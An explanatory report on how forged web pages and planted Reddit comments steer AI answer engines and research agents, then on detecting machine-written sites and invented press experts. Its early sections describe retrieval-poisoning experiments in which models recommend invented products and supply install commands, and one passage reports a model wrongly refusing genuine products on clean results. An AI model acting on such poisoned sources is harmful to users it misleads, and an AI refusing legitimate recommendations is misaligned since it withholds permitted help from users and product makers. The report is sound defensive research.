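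The second was to run the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with its default settings. That helped DeepSeek and MiniMax, but on Gemini 3 Flash the overall rate rose to 34.1%, and success with the single forged institution rose by 31.8 points, to about 59%. The researchers did not find out which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A defence that helps one model may make another worse, so each combination of model and defence needs its own test.

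The most resistant models avoided forgeries for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected that the forged results looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case, which suggests that it relied mostly on its training. Relying on training keeps out forgeries, but presumably also recent news. Searching more does not help much if a model cannot tell which pages are reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, about five times per case, and still failed in 9.1% of attacks.

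A suspicious model can also reject accurate information. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons, known as skills, that would let OpenClaw carry out ten sensitive tasks. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. Claude gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or a way to add such skills was genuine or safe, though both exist. When three forged sources then promoted an invented skill, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and supplied the command to install it.

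In 18 similar attacks across three families of add-ons, Claude accepted none of the fakes, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude rejected genuine products in a narrower range of settings. It did not do so in three clean tests with another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight with ordinary developer tools, and in four of the OpenClaw scenarios it stopped doing so when the task only involved reading information. Even so, the makers of OpenClaw lost every useful recommendation through no fault of their own. This is the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe, here falling on a genuine product in a category where forgery is plausible.

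The zero success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also calls for some caution, because no successes in 264 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Chen and colleagues used the same forgeries on every model, and an attacker who kept revising the pages against one model, as CORE does with product descriptions, might do better. They also used GPT-5.4-mini as a writer of forged pages, a test subject and a judge. A Claude model agreed with all of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts in a sample they checked, and repeating some attacks with pages rewritten by Claude gave the same general pattern.

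### Research agents and user posts

Deep-research agents are AI answer engines that run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied what happens when some of the sources are pages that anyone can edit or comment on. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all using Google results and GPT-4o-mini. User-generated pages, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions on a topic.

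That makes those pages valuable to a forger. To measure the danger without deceiving anyone, Zhang and colleagues altered the search results before they reached the agent. Whenever a chosen page came up, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the summary the agent saw. The researchers report separately how often each step happened.

| With one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
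|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's search returned the page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, counting only runs in which the page came up | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Across all questions, the reports cited the altered page in 34% to 61% of cases and named the product in 22% to 37%. The study's abstract gives the citation rate as 38% to 51%, but those figures are from the last row of a table. Co-STORM cited the page every time its search returned it, because it passes along every summary unfiltered. OmniThink first selects the passages most similar to each section of the report, which removed some of the planted text.

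The effect also persisted when the planted text made up at most 4% of everything the agents had retrieved. In this version, the agents read whole Reddit threads with the planted text at the end, and their reports named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the thread came up.

Results varied widely by topic. The chosen pages hardly ever came up for muscle-growth and weight-loss supplements, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites dominate those results. An invented cryptocurrency also did badly, even when the agents saw it. But after moderators of supplement forums said that sellers were already trying this tactic, the team tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums, mainly about substances with little evidence to support them. The altered page came up for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named a compound that does not exist.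 A liver capsule with no clinical trials would be closer to the substances in these questions.

The obvious defence is to ignore user posts altogether. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites that host them in Co-STORM and had another language model grade the reports from 1 to 5. The average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The agent did not search for replacements, so it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between safety and quality, though the average grade fell by only about 1%.

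There is good reason to distrust such a small figure, because the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and a report can read just as well without first-hand accounts. Someone who wants to know what a month on a drug feels like, or how to cancel a difficult subscription, may learn more from a forum than from any official page. Google added experience to its rating handbook for the same reason. The test did not ask people with such questions which report helped them, as a fair test would.

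Standard filters did poorly because they flag text with low probability under a language model. The planted text was more predictable than what real people had posted, so the filters would have removed the genuine comments first. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because an altered report differed less from its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic differed from each other.

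Triedman said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a short text very similar to the question can be especially convincing to a model, which fits Wan and colleagues' findings on relevance. Zhang said in the same article that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. The experiment did not compare the two, and commercial products vary in how much they cite user-generated pages. For the same 176 questions, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such pages, while OpenAI's took 0.4%, or three of 748.

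### A score built to resist inflation

If models are easy to impress, one response is to score pages with a fixed formula that nobody can push very far. Bajemon and Rochet built one. It measures eleven features of a page's text, including the density of statistics, quotable sentences and citations, gives each a value f from 0 to 100, and adds them up with weights w:

score = w₁ × 100√(f₁/100) + … + w₁₁ × 100√(f₁₁/100)

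The square root, like the logarithm in Google's formula, gives diminishing returns. Raising a feature from 0 to 25 adds 50 points before weighting, and raising it from 25 to 50 adds only 21 more. The weights add up to 1, so each one caps what its feature can contribute. Statistics have a weight of 0.051, so going from none to the maximum adds about 5 points out of 100.

Bajemon and Rochet tested the formula on 500 pages. Adding more of one favoured feature could gain at most 6.1 points, and hardly any scoring method has such a limit. That largest gain came from adding quotations. Adding eight times as many gained only 3.5 points, and adding large amounts of quotations, statistics and references together gained 4.5.

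The score is much worse at recognising spam. Bajemon and Rochet measured detection by the chance that the score ranks a random spam page below a harmless page of similar length, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.85 for heavy keyword stuffing, a kind of spam they had used in developing the score. It was between 0.41 and 0.52 for three kinds they had not used, which were injected links, keywords scattered through the text, and padding with stock marketing phrases. A simple count of repeated words detected the injected links (0.86) and scattered keywords (0.88), but nothing they tried detected the padding.

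The score is also a weak predictor of which page an AI answer will cite. Its rank correlation with citation among five competing pages was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because a score that ignores the question ranks the same pages in the same order for every question. The score is also based only on the text, so an accurate, well-organised article would score as well under an invented specialist's name as under a real one's.

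### How the forged page reaches the model

Nearly all of these experiments skip the hardest step for a forger, getting a search engine to return the page. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research keeps the pool of candidate pages fixed, so that only the wording varies. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of wording, but the success rates apply only to pages that a search engine has already returned.

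| Study | How the altered page reached the model | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Google had already ranked the original in its top five | A larger share of the answer |
| Puerto and colleagues | The researchers supplied a fixed set of up to ten pages | An earlier citation |
| Kong and colleagues | The researchers supplied links to the pages | First place among six versions |
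| Chen and colleagues | The researchers put it at the top of the results | A recommendation of the target |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's own search had to return the host page | The report names the target |

Zhang and colleagues' data show how much it matters whether a page comes up in the search. With Co-STORM, the page came up 60.6% of the time and the report named the product in 50.6% of those cases, so about 31% of all reports named it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the page always came up. If forged pages reached the top three results for only one question in 20 (a hypothetical figure), Gemini 3 Flash's 73% rate for seemingly independent sources would fall below 4%.

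Making a page slightly harder to reach can also change the result. When Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the address of a brand's main page and left it to open the products from there, CORE's share of first places fell from 76% to 46%, though it barely changed on Grok. They also cite SAGEO Arena, an earlier benchmark that simulated the whole process from search to answer. It showed that gains at the answering stage can disappear because the rewritten page does worse in the search.

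Google's defences work mainly at this first step. Three new sites that agree about a liver capsule would start with no trusted links and a poor Q* score, so they should rarely appear for a health question, let alone fill the top three places. Chen and colleagues recognise this by assuming that the attacker controls no government site, university site or Wikipedia page. Zhang and colleagues' route is easier because the forger does not need a site. A comment on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's existing rank, much as an article on a hospital's website benefits from the hospital's reputation. An agent that runs dozens of searches gives such a thread many chances to appear.

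A real planted comment would have to get past the forum's moderators, stay up until Google recorded the new version of the page, and appear in the part that the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues tested only the last step, by putting the planted text at the end of whole threads. They did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research products, because that would have meant posting false claims on the public web.

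## Measurements: how much machine-written material reaches search results

A forged page can influence an AI answer only if a search engine returns it, and most of the experiments did not test whether one would. Several research groups have since tried to count how often search engines and AI answer engines return machine-written pages. Publishers rarely label these pages, so nearly every count relies on a detector and includes its errors. A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

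### When clumsy prose gave machines away

In 2020, a detector of machine-written text could also give a search engine some indication of a page's quality. Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google tested this in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020). They ran OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text on 500 million English web pages. They then picked 105 long pages, 35 each from the top, middle and bottom of the detector's range, and asked two people to rate the writing. The raters gave 0 to incomprehensible or illogical text, 1 to comprehensible text with frequent mistakes, and 2 to reasonably good writing.

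The detector's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier trained on spam emails reached only 0.45, but this is a weak comparison because spam emails do not look much like web pages. Choosing pages from the extremes of a scale also tends to raise a correlation. The result was still useful because the detector needed no examples of good and bad pages to learn from.

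Many of the pages that most resembled GPT-2's output may not have come from a language model. Bahri and colleagues inspected the top 0.01% and found text apparently translated out of English and back, sites selling essays to students, strings of keywords meant for search engines, and pornographic sites with long hidden passages of nonsense.

The method worked because GPT-2 wrote badly, so pages that resembled its output tended to be hard to follow. Those raters would give a current model's writing a 2 on almost any topic, and a detector that recognises its prose picks out fluent pages. The detector was a learned proxy for quality that stopped working when language models improved, without anybody trying to game it.

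Bahri and colleagues also measured only language, leaving out accuracy, links and the site's reputation. A page can be machine-written, low-quality or deceptive without being the other two, though people often treat these as the same complaint. A liver specialist might have a language model draft a leaflet and then correct every line, which could produce an excellent machine-written page. The students who wrote for content farms produced poor pages by hand. A copywriter who invents a doctor deceives readers whether or not software is involved. Modern detectors estimate only whether a person or a machine wrote the words.

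### How DeGenTWeb classifies a site

Judging one page at a time is unreliable, because some people write predictably and some machine text looks human. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites instead, on the reasoning that a detector will be right more often than wrong if the same source wrote most of a site's pages.

1. Software collects pages from a site and extracts the main text, leaving out menus and footers.
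2. Filters discard pages that are not in English or have fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also remove pages that consist mostly of lists or fragments, and pages that share more than half their text with others on the site.
3. If at least 15 pages remain, the method uses 15 of them. Otherwise the site gets no label.
4. Binoculars, a free detector, gives each page a score based on how predictable its text is to language models. A lower score means that a language model is more likely to have written the page.
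5. The 15 scores become nine numbers, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile.
6. A simple classifier gives each of those numbers a weight, adds a constant and labels the site according to whether the total falls above or below zero:

w₁q₁₀ + w₂q₂₀ + … + w₉q₉₀ + b

Here q₁₀ is the 10th percentile, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Percentiles help because a site written entirely by a model will have low scores throughout, while a human site with a few oddly predictable pages will have them only at the bottom of its range. The classifier fits only ten numbers, so it has little capacity to memorise its training data.

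To train and test the classifier, He and Govindan needed sites whose authorship they knew. For human writing, they used 10,000 sites that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had saved in 2014. For machine writing, they took 1,172 of those sites and had a language model summarise each page in a few words, then write a new page from the summary alone. They used eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the classifier on half the sites, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 30 times with different halves.

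In nine out of ten trials, the classifier wrongly labelled at most 0.12% of the human sites, or six out of 5,000, and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. With only one page per site, it would have missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites. Without most of its filters, it mislabelled 1.7% of human sites and missed 13.7% of machine-written ones. One site it mislabelled hosts the Bible, which is so common in language models' training data that its text is highly predictable to them.

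A low false positive rate matters because most sites are still human-written. Suppose 50 sites in a sample of 1,000 are machine-written and the detector finds all of them. If it also flags 1% of the 950 human-written sites, that adds about ten false alarms, so about one in six flagged sites is human-written. At a false positive rate of 0.12%, there would be about one false alarm, and about one in 50 flagged sites would be human-written.

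He and Govindan also tested 328 sites where a model had rewritten human-written text. The classifier labelled at most three of them machine-written in any trial, so the label mostly excludes human writing polished by AI.

### Sites made with 2026 models

DeGenTWeb missed only about 2% of the sites made in 2025 with the AI website builder from Wix, a web-hosting company. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 new sites with it, and DeGenTWeb detected none of them.

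They then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method classified every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol) as human-written. It missed up to 86% of sites by Claude Sonnet 5.5, and between 0% and 29% of those by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but the five models whose sites all went undetected include some of the most widely used. L2D, the best of the other free detectors on the new Wix sites, still missed 43% of them when it replaced Binoculars.

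A commercial detector called Pangram identified all the new Wix sites. He and Govindan also tested it on 660 Wix blog posts and 660 pages from 2014, and it classified every one correctly. Any single cut-off on the Binoculars score would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them. However, they estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, against about $300 with Binoculars. They therefore used Binoculars for their counts and treat the results as lower bounds.

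Other tests of Pangram have been less favorable. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found that Pangram correctly classified all of 200 old human texts and 200 new machine-made ones. But it classed as human about 31% of another 105 articles, which came from seven sites that journalists had reported as producing AI "slop". GPTZero, a rival detector, classed about 30% as human. Allaham and Diakopoulos assumed that a machine had written all 105 articles but could not check, so people may have written some of those that the detectors appeared to miss. The marketing agency Graphite also tested Pangram for its own count, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, and got different results.

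| Test of Pangram | Human text it flagged | Machine text it missed |
|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan, pages from 2014 and Wix posts | 0 of 660 | 0 of 660 |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, benchmark texts | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, articles from reported "slop" sites | Not tested | About 31% of 105 |
| Graphite, articles dated 2020 to 2022 and new AI articles | 1.8% of about 15,700 | 1.4% of 6,000 |

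Graphite's 1.8% may overstate the rate of false alarms. Its sample consisted of articles dated before ChatGPT's release but collected in a March 2026 crawl, and publishers could have rewritten some of them with AI before then. Across the table, detectors do best on text that researchers generated with a model for the test. Less is known about how they do on text that publishers have edited.

### Document structure and upload patterns

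Publishers can disguise machine text by rewording it, and free tools do this automatically. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) looked for traits that survive rewording. It used 2,250 blog posts from 268 company websites, all archived before ChatGPT's release, and had five models each write a version of every post from a short brief. A language model then answered 203 questions about every post, 176 of them about its structure, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section. A classifier learned which answers go with machine authorship.

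AI posts tended to announce their argument at the start, contrast a modern approach with an outdated one, use a confident institutional voice and restate the thesis at the end. Human posts were more often short and more often mentioned particular dates. Using only the structural questions, the classifier scored 97.0 out of 100 on companies it had not seen before. The score is macro-F1, which counts human and machine posts equally. After each model had reworded its own posts, the classifier scored 96.1.

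The classifier that scored 97.0 missed only nine of 1,450 AI posts but wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human ones, or 6.9%. Among 1,000 posts of which 50 were machine-written, it would wrongly flag about 65 human posts, more than the number of AI posts it would catch. It might help confirm a suspicion, but it would work poorly for scanning the web.

Madler sells a GEO product, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he released his questions and code so that others could check the work. Publishers can study the questions too, and anyone can now ask a model to skip the opening thesis and the closing summary. He did not test text produced that way, commercial "humanizer" tools, or posts that people and AI wrote together.

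Google researchers tried a different approach on video. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system for an "online video platform" that Madler identifies as YouTube. One part groups accounts that the same person or script probably controls, using private signals such as when accounts are active and how they use Google's programming interface. Another part checks content for signs of synthetic production. A version of Google's Gemini model then assesses each channel from a summary that includes its upload rate and recurring phrases in its titles. The system mainly targets coordinated groups of accounts, which reduces the risk to lone creators trying out AI tools.

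Among channels with videos in which a synthetic voice reads out stories, 95% of those the system marked for automatic removal had broken the rules, and the system found 83% of all the channels that had. For sexual content made with AI, 95% of the marked channels had also broken the rules, but the system found only 68% of those that had. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), in a shorter abstract with the same title, report that the platform removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. The groups averaged fewer than three channels each, so most of these operations were small. Only Google can check these figures, because the signals are private.

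*Chameleon Channels* (2025), an independent study of YouTube, supports the same conclusion. It examined channels that someone had taken over or bought and then repurposed. Gaps in a channel's upload history, the time between its videos, and the use of AI were all useful signs of such a change.

Upload patterns are harder to disguise than wording, because an operator who slows down to look human gives up the volume that made automation attractive. Websites show a similar pattern. Among established sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results, the median machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. A newspaper that hires more reporters would also publish faster, so a faster pace is a reason for suspicion but not proof of machine writing.

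### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates range from 7% to 74%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | Sites in Common Crawl, January 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | Only the sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages crawled in July 2026 | 10% |
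| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |
| Ahrefs | Newly crawled pages with any AI involvement | 74% |

He and Govindan classified 117,069 sites and found that 8,526 (7.3%) were machine-written. They had drawn about 1.3 million sites at random, but only 9% had at least 15 usable pages. The 7.3% therefore describes sites with a fair amount of English prose and excludes smaller ones, such as a clinic's six-page website.

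They dated each site by the earliest archived copy among its sampled pages. The machine-written share rose from 2.0% among sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% among those from early 2025, then fell to 20.9% among those from early 2026. The fall probably reflects a limit of the detector, Binoculars, because models it cannot recognise came into use during that period. The 2026 figure is also based on only 2,839 sites.

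In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, a freely available version of the commercial detector, on a random sample of 10,000 English web pages. One in ten showed significant signs of AI writing. When they excluded pages older than ChatGPT, the share rose to over a third.

In the samples from early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and most of those must be false alarms. The .edu and .gov figures could therefore be largely error as well. TrustRank's designers chose their seeds from sites of this kind, which by this measure are still almost entirely human-written.

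The two highest figures come from Graphite and Ahrefs, which sell marketing services or tools. Graphite averaged the results of three AI detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 55,400 articles and counted an article as AI-generated if most of it was AI-written or AI-assisted. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Graphite only included pages with code identifying them as articles, which professional publishers are more likely to add than hobbyists. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) points out that people also use AI to outline, draft or edit, which blurs the line between AI-generated and human-written articles. According to Madler's summary, Ahrefs counted any AI involvement, so its 74% would include a page on which AI had rewritten a paragraph.

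Some sites switched to machine writing after ChatGPT's release. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before the release and four from after it. On 4,774 of them (14%), the later pages looked clearly more machine-like. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the dates on each site's pages 200 times and got an average of only 334 such sites. On one site about employee benefits, the later posts were shorter and more formulaic but carried the same author's name, so the byline gave readers no sign of the change.

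### What search engines return

Complaints that search engines return too much optimised commercial writing predate worries about AI. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the reviews that the search engines returned contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Pages with these links tended to have simpler text. The study did not establish whether people or software wrote the reviews.

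He and Govindan came closer to measuring machine writing in search results. They turned the titles of 10,000 random articles from the how-to site wikiHow into Bing queries and collected the top 20 results for each between February and August 2025. The results led to 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough usable pages to classify. Of those, 2,470 (13.6%) were machine-written. This figure is probably less of an underestimate than the 2026 figure for Common Crawl, because the searches predate the 2026 models that defeat the detector.

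At least one machine-written site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. That sounds like a flood, but a small share of results is enough to produce it. If each result had the same independent chance p of coming from a machine-written site, the chance of seeing at least one among ten results would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which equals 43.8% when p is about 5.6%. For 20 results, 63.5% corresponds to about 4.9%. So roughly one result in 20 would be enough to affect nearly two thirds of searches, as long as such sites were spread evenly over the queries. If they cluster on some topics, the share of results would be higher. All these figures also count every unclassified site as human-written, because the method gives them no label.

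Bing ranked the two kinds of site almost equally. Machine-written sites had a median position of 12 and an average of 11.7, compared with 11 and 11.2 for the others, and each kind of site appeared about six times. These comparisons cover only sites that reached the top 20, so the data would look the same if Bing excluded many machine-written sites altogether and ranked the rest like any others.

Graphite says its own separate study found AI-generated articles largely absent from Google and ChatGPT, and suggests that this is why publishers stopped increasing the share of such articles. Google may filter these pages better than Bing does, but the two studies also differ because Graphite judges articles and He and Govindan judge sites. Graphite also sells advice on how to appear in search results. Nobody has yet repeated the Bing measurement on Google with the same method, so the size of any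 difference between the engines is unknown.

Of the 2,470 machine-written sites in Bing's results, 1,669 had archived pages from before 2023. Some of these domains had previously belonged to someone else or stood empty. CGS.org, for example, was the website of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, in 1997, and later hosted general blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Other sites had been active all along, but their writing changed. On 883 of these, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the pages archived before ChatGPT's release as machine-written, and 65.3% of those archived afterwards. If a search engine by default rates a new page as highly as the rest of its domain, machine-written pages on such a site can benefit from the reputation of its earlier human-written ones.

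Much of this material seems to be published to make money. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertisements, affiliate links or a service to sell, compared with 59.9% of the others. Many of the machine-written sites shared an owner with other sites. They were also less likely to invite subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests that their owners earn money from single visits rather than from returning readers. Bing's results did not show the same gap in motive, perhaps because people who publish how-to advice usually want to earn money from it, however they write it.

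### What AI answer engines cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos used Pangram to check the sources cited in AI answers. They used the ordinary user interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ask 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram classified 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated.

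| Engine | Share of all its cited sources judged AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The percentages for each engine are shares of everything it cited, including sources that the researchers could not read. These unreadable sources, which included PDF files, videos and pages that were no longer available, made up 27% of the total across all four engines. If none of them were AI-generated, the overall share would fall from 16% to 11.6%. But if Pangram missed 31% of AI-written sources, as it may have done with the "slop" articles, the true share among readable sources would be about 23%. The comparison between engines is more reliable than any single percentage because the same detector judged all four, although an engine that cites many unreadable files would appear to cite less AI-generated material than it does.

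Health questions had the largest share of AI-generated sources, 16.3% even when the total includes sources that could not be read. Some of these AI-generated sources were on well-known sites, including PubMed Central (the US government's archive of medical papers), Reddit and the *Times of India*. A medical researcher may have used AI to improve the English in a sound paper, and Allaham and Diakopoulos say they cannot tell whether the AI-generated pages on government sites are good or bad. They checked 200 flagged sources by hand for a statement that the author had used AI, and found none. An undisclosed machine-written health article under an invented name would be deceptive, but most people would not say the same of an undisclosed language edit.

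Google's AI Overviews appear to cite more reputable sites than those in the ordinary results beside them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Of these, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview, and the share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. Xu and colleagues rated sites from 0 to 1 on a scale that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of results.

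That gap is large and appeared in all 19 subject areas, although in three of them it was too small to rule out chance. It covers only rated sites, which accounted for 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links. The rest were mostly social platforms and companies' own websites, which would include a supplement seller's. Only 278 of the searches were about health, and more than half were about sport. Earlier work, using broader categories of site, reached the opposite conclusion about credibility. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on health, also cites research on other subjects in which AI Overviews relied more on user-generated content than traditional results did. A system can cite both Reuters and anonymous posts more often than traditional results do if it cites fewer sources of middling credibility.

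Nearly 30% of the sites that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Some may have been on the second page, and Google may have found others by running related searches. Counts of machine-written sites in the top results therefore do not show how many machine-written pages an AI answer draws on.

Xu and colleagues also broke the answers into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the cited pages. About 11% lacked proper support. Most often the cited pages did not mention the claim, but they contradicted 2.7% of all claims. Answers that cited more credible sites were not much more faithful to them, so better sources would not by themselves fix the problem.

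Their credibility rating applies to a whole site, or occasionally a section of it, and they did not try to detect AI writing. A machine-written article in a respected newspaper would get the newspaper's score, and so would a human-written article that quotes an invented liver specialist.

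## Press investigations: invented experts quoted for links

Press Gazette, a trade publication for British journalists, began exposing invented experts quoted in the press in April 2025 and was still finding new ones in September 2026. Its reporter Rob Waugh did most of the work by writing to the experts, contacting the companies they claimed to work for and looking for them on professional registers. His articles name the people, newspapers and businesses involved.

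### How a quotation becomes a link

A reporter who needs a comment quickly can post a request on a journalist sourcing service such as ResponseSource or Qwoted, which passes it to PR people. They reply with quotes from their clients. If the reporter uses a quote, the article names the client and sometimes links to its website. That link can help the client's search ranking even if the quote is about something the client doesn't sell, such as pillowcases.

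Invented experts fit easily into this process. According to Waugh's *Virtual reality* (2025), Laura Purkess, consumer features editor of *The Sun*, received large batches of apparently AI-written comments from a PR person who gave no surname or agency. This person often sent three or more finished quotes, on almost any subject, within an hour of a request.

People who reply to many journalists' requests have a good chance of being quoted. In Waugh's *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* (2025), Tom Ritchie, president of the company that owns ResponseSource, estimated that one reply in 20 ends up in a story. At that rate, 100 replies would bring five mentions. Invented experts may do better or worse than average, and not every mention includes a link.

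Ritchie also explained how an apparently fake expert had got through. ResponseSource ran background checks on organisations when they signed up, and this expert belonged to one that also had real spokespeople. Once a journalist and a source start emailing each other, the service cannot see their messages.

Companies can also send journalists unrequested press releases that already include an expert's quotes. Most of the biggest cases worked this way.

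Some companies invent experts because real ones don't want to be associated with them. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, director of publishing at Gentoo Media, gave a talk called "Fake EEAT Till You Make EEAT" at the 2025 Brighton SEO conference. She told Waugh for *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (2025) that flower shops easily find people to write for them, while gambling sites struggle.

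### A psychologist who would not take calls

The first investigation centred on Barbara Santini, supposedly a London psychologist. Journalists at titles including *Vogue*, the *Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail* had quoted Santini for years on subjects ranging from friendship in old age to astral projection. Santini appeared online mostly on the website of Peaches and Screams, a sex toy retailer, and on sites selling cannabis products and vapes. Waugh found no LinkedIn profile and no entry on the UK's professional registers of psychologists. Qwoted had already closed a Santini account because of doubts about the user's credentials and login location.

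Santini refused to take calls, described the credentials as "a matter of record" and threatened to sue for defamation. Waugh wrote at the time that he was taking no position on whether Santini was invented. Two months later, having heard nothing from Santini's lawyers, he wrote that Santini did not exist.

By then Waugh had also spoken to a former employee of the retailer, who wanted to remain anonymous. The employee said that staff knew some of the experts they quoted were fictional, but said only that there "could be something unusual about" Santini. The evidence that Santini was invented is strong but circumstantial. Nobody has confirmed it or produced a psychologist of that name.

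The employee was more definite about Charlotte Cremers, a supposed London GP linked to the same retailer. In 2023, Byline Times had searched the general medical register, which any reporter could have done in a few minutes, and found no mention of Cremers.

In a third case, "Rebecca Leigh", a science educator, had offered a journalist a detailed comment on the carbon footprint of avocados. Waugh asked for a photograph with a hand in front of the face, which was then difficult to produce with image software, and the replies stopped. Academized, the essay-writing company that listed Leigh as one of its writers, admitted to him that the name and photograph were not real. It said that the profile described a real writer and that it promised its writers anonymity.

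### Three agencies and a website for tradespeople

Santini worked through requests, but other operations sent press releases in bulk. Waugh's *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* (2025) describes three agencies, Signal The News, Relay The Update and Inform The Audience, with identical website designs and links to Romanian companies. Two of the sites still displayed "Buy full template". Their releases quoted people such as a chef with decades of experience who was extremely hard to find online.

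Lisa Minot, head of travel at *The Sun*, asked for proof that a former British Airways pilot in one release was real, and got no answer. Signal The News insisted that the lottery winners in one of its campaigns, who had supposedly lost their winning tickets, were real. Waugh later called those stories fabrications. None of the agencies replied to the broader charge that they were sending out AI-written releases full of fake people. Their clients, including the retailer Plumbworld and the travel company Ski Vertigo, would not comment either, so it is unclear whether the clients knew how the agencies were getting the links.

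The largest network belonged to MyJobQuote, a British website for booking tradespeople. NeoMam Studios, a marketing agency that campaigns against deceptive PR, searched press releases on Cision, a large distribution service, for experts it could not trace. Waugh then searched Google and Google News by hand for articles that quoted them. In *Dubious experts deployed by MyJobQuote published more than 600 times* (2025), he reported finding more than 600 articles from a four-year period, quoting at least 15 experts in total.

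Fiona Jenkins, supposedly a gardener with a 25-year career, appeared 172 times. Waugh found no social media account, no way to hire Jenkins and no photograph of Jenkins in a garden. The image detector SightEngine rated the profile picture 99% likely to be AI-generated.

A detector's score is weak evidence by itself, because a real gardener might use a generated portrait. It is much stranger that none of the 15 could be hired, since the company's business is finding customers for tradespeople. MyJobQuote did not reply to repeated questions. A week after the report, Waugh's *Cision investigates and MyJobQuote maintains silence over fake experts network* (2025) noted that none of the experts had come forward or complained. Fifteen genuine tradespeople would probably not all have kept quiet while a trade publication questioned their existence.

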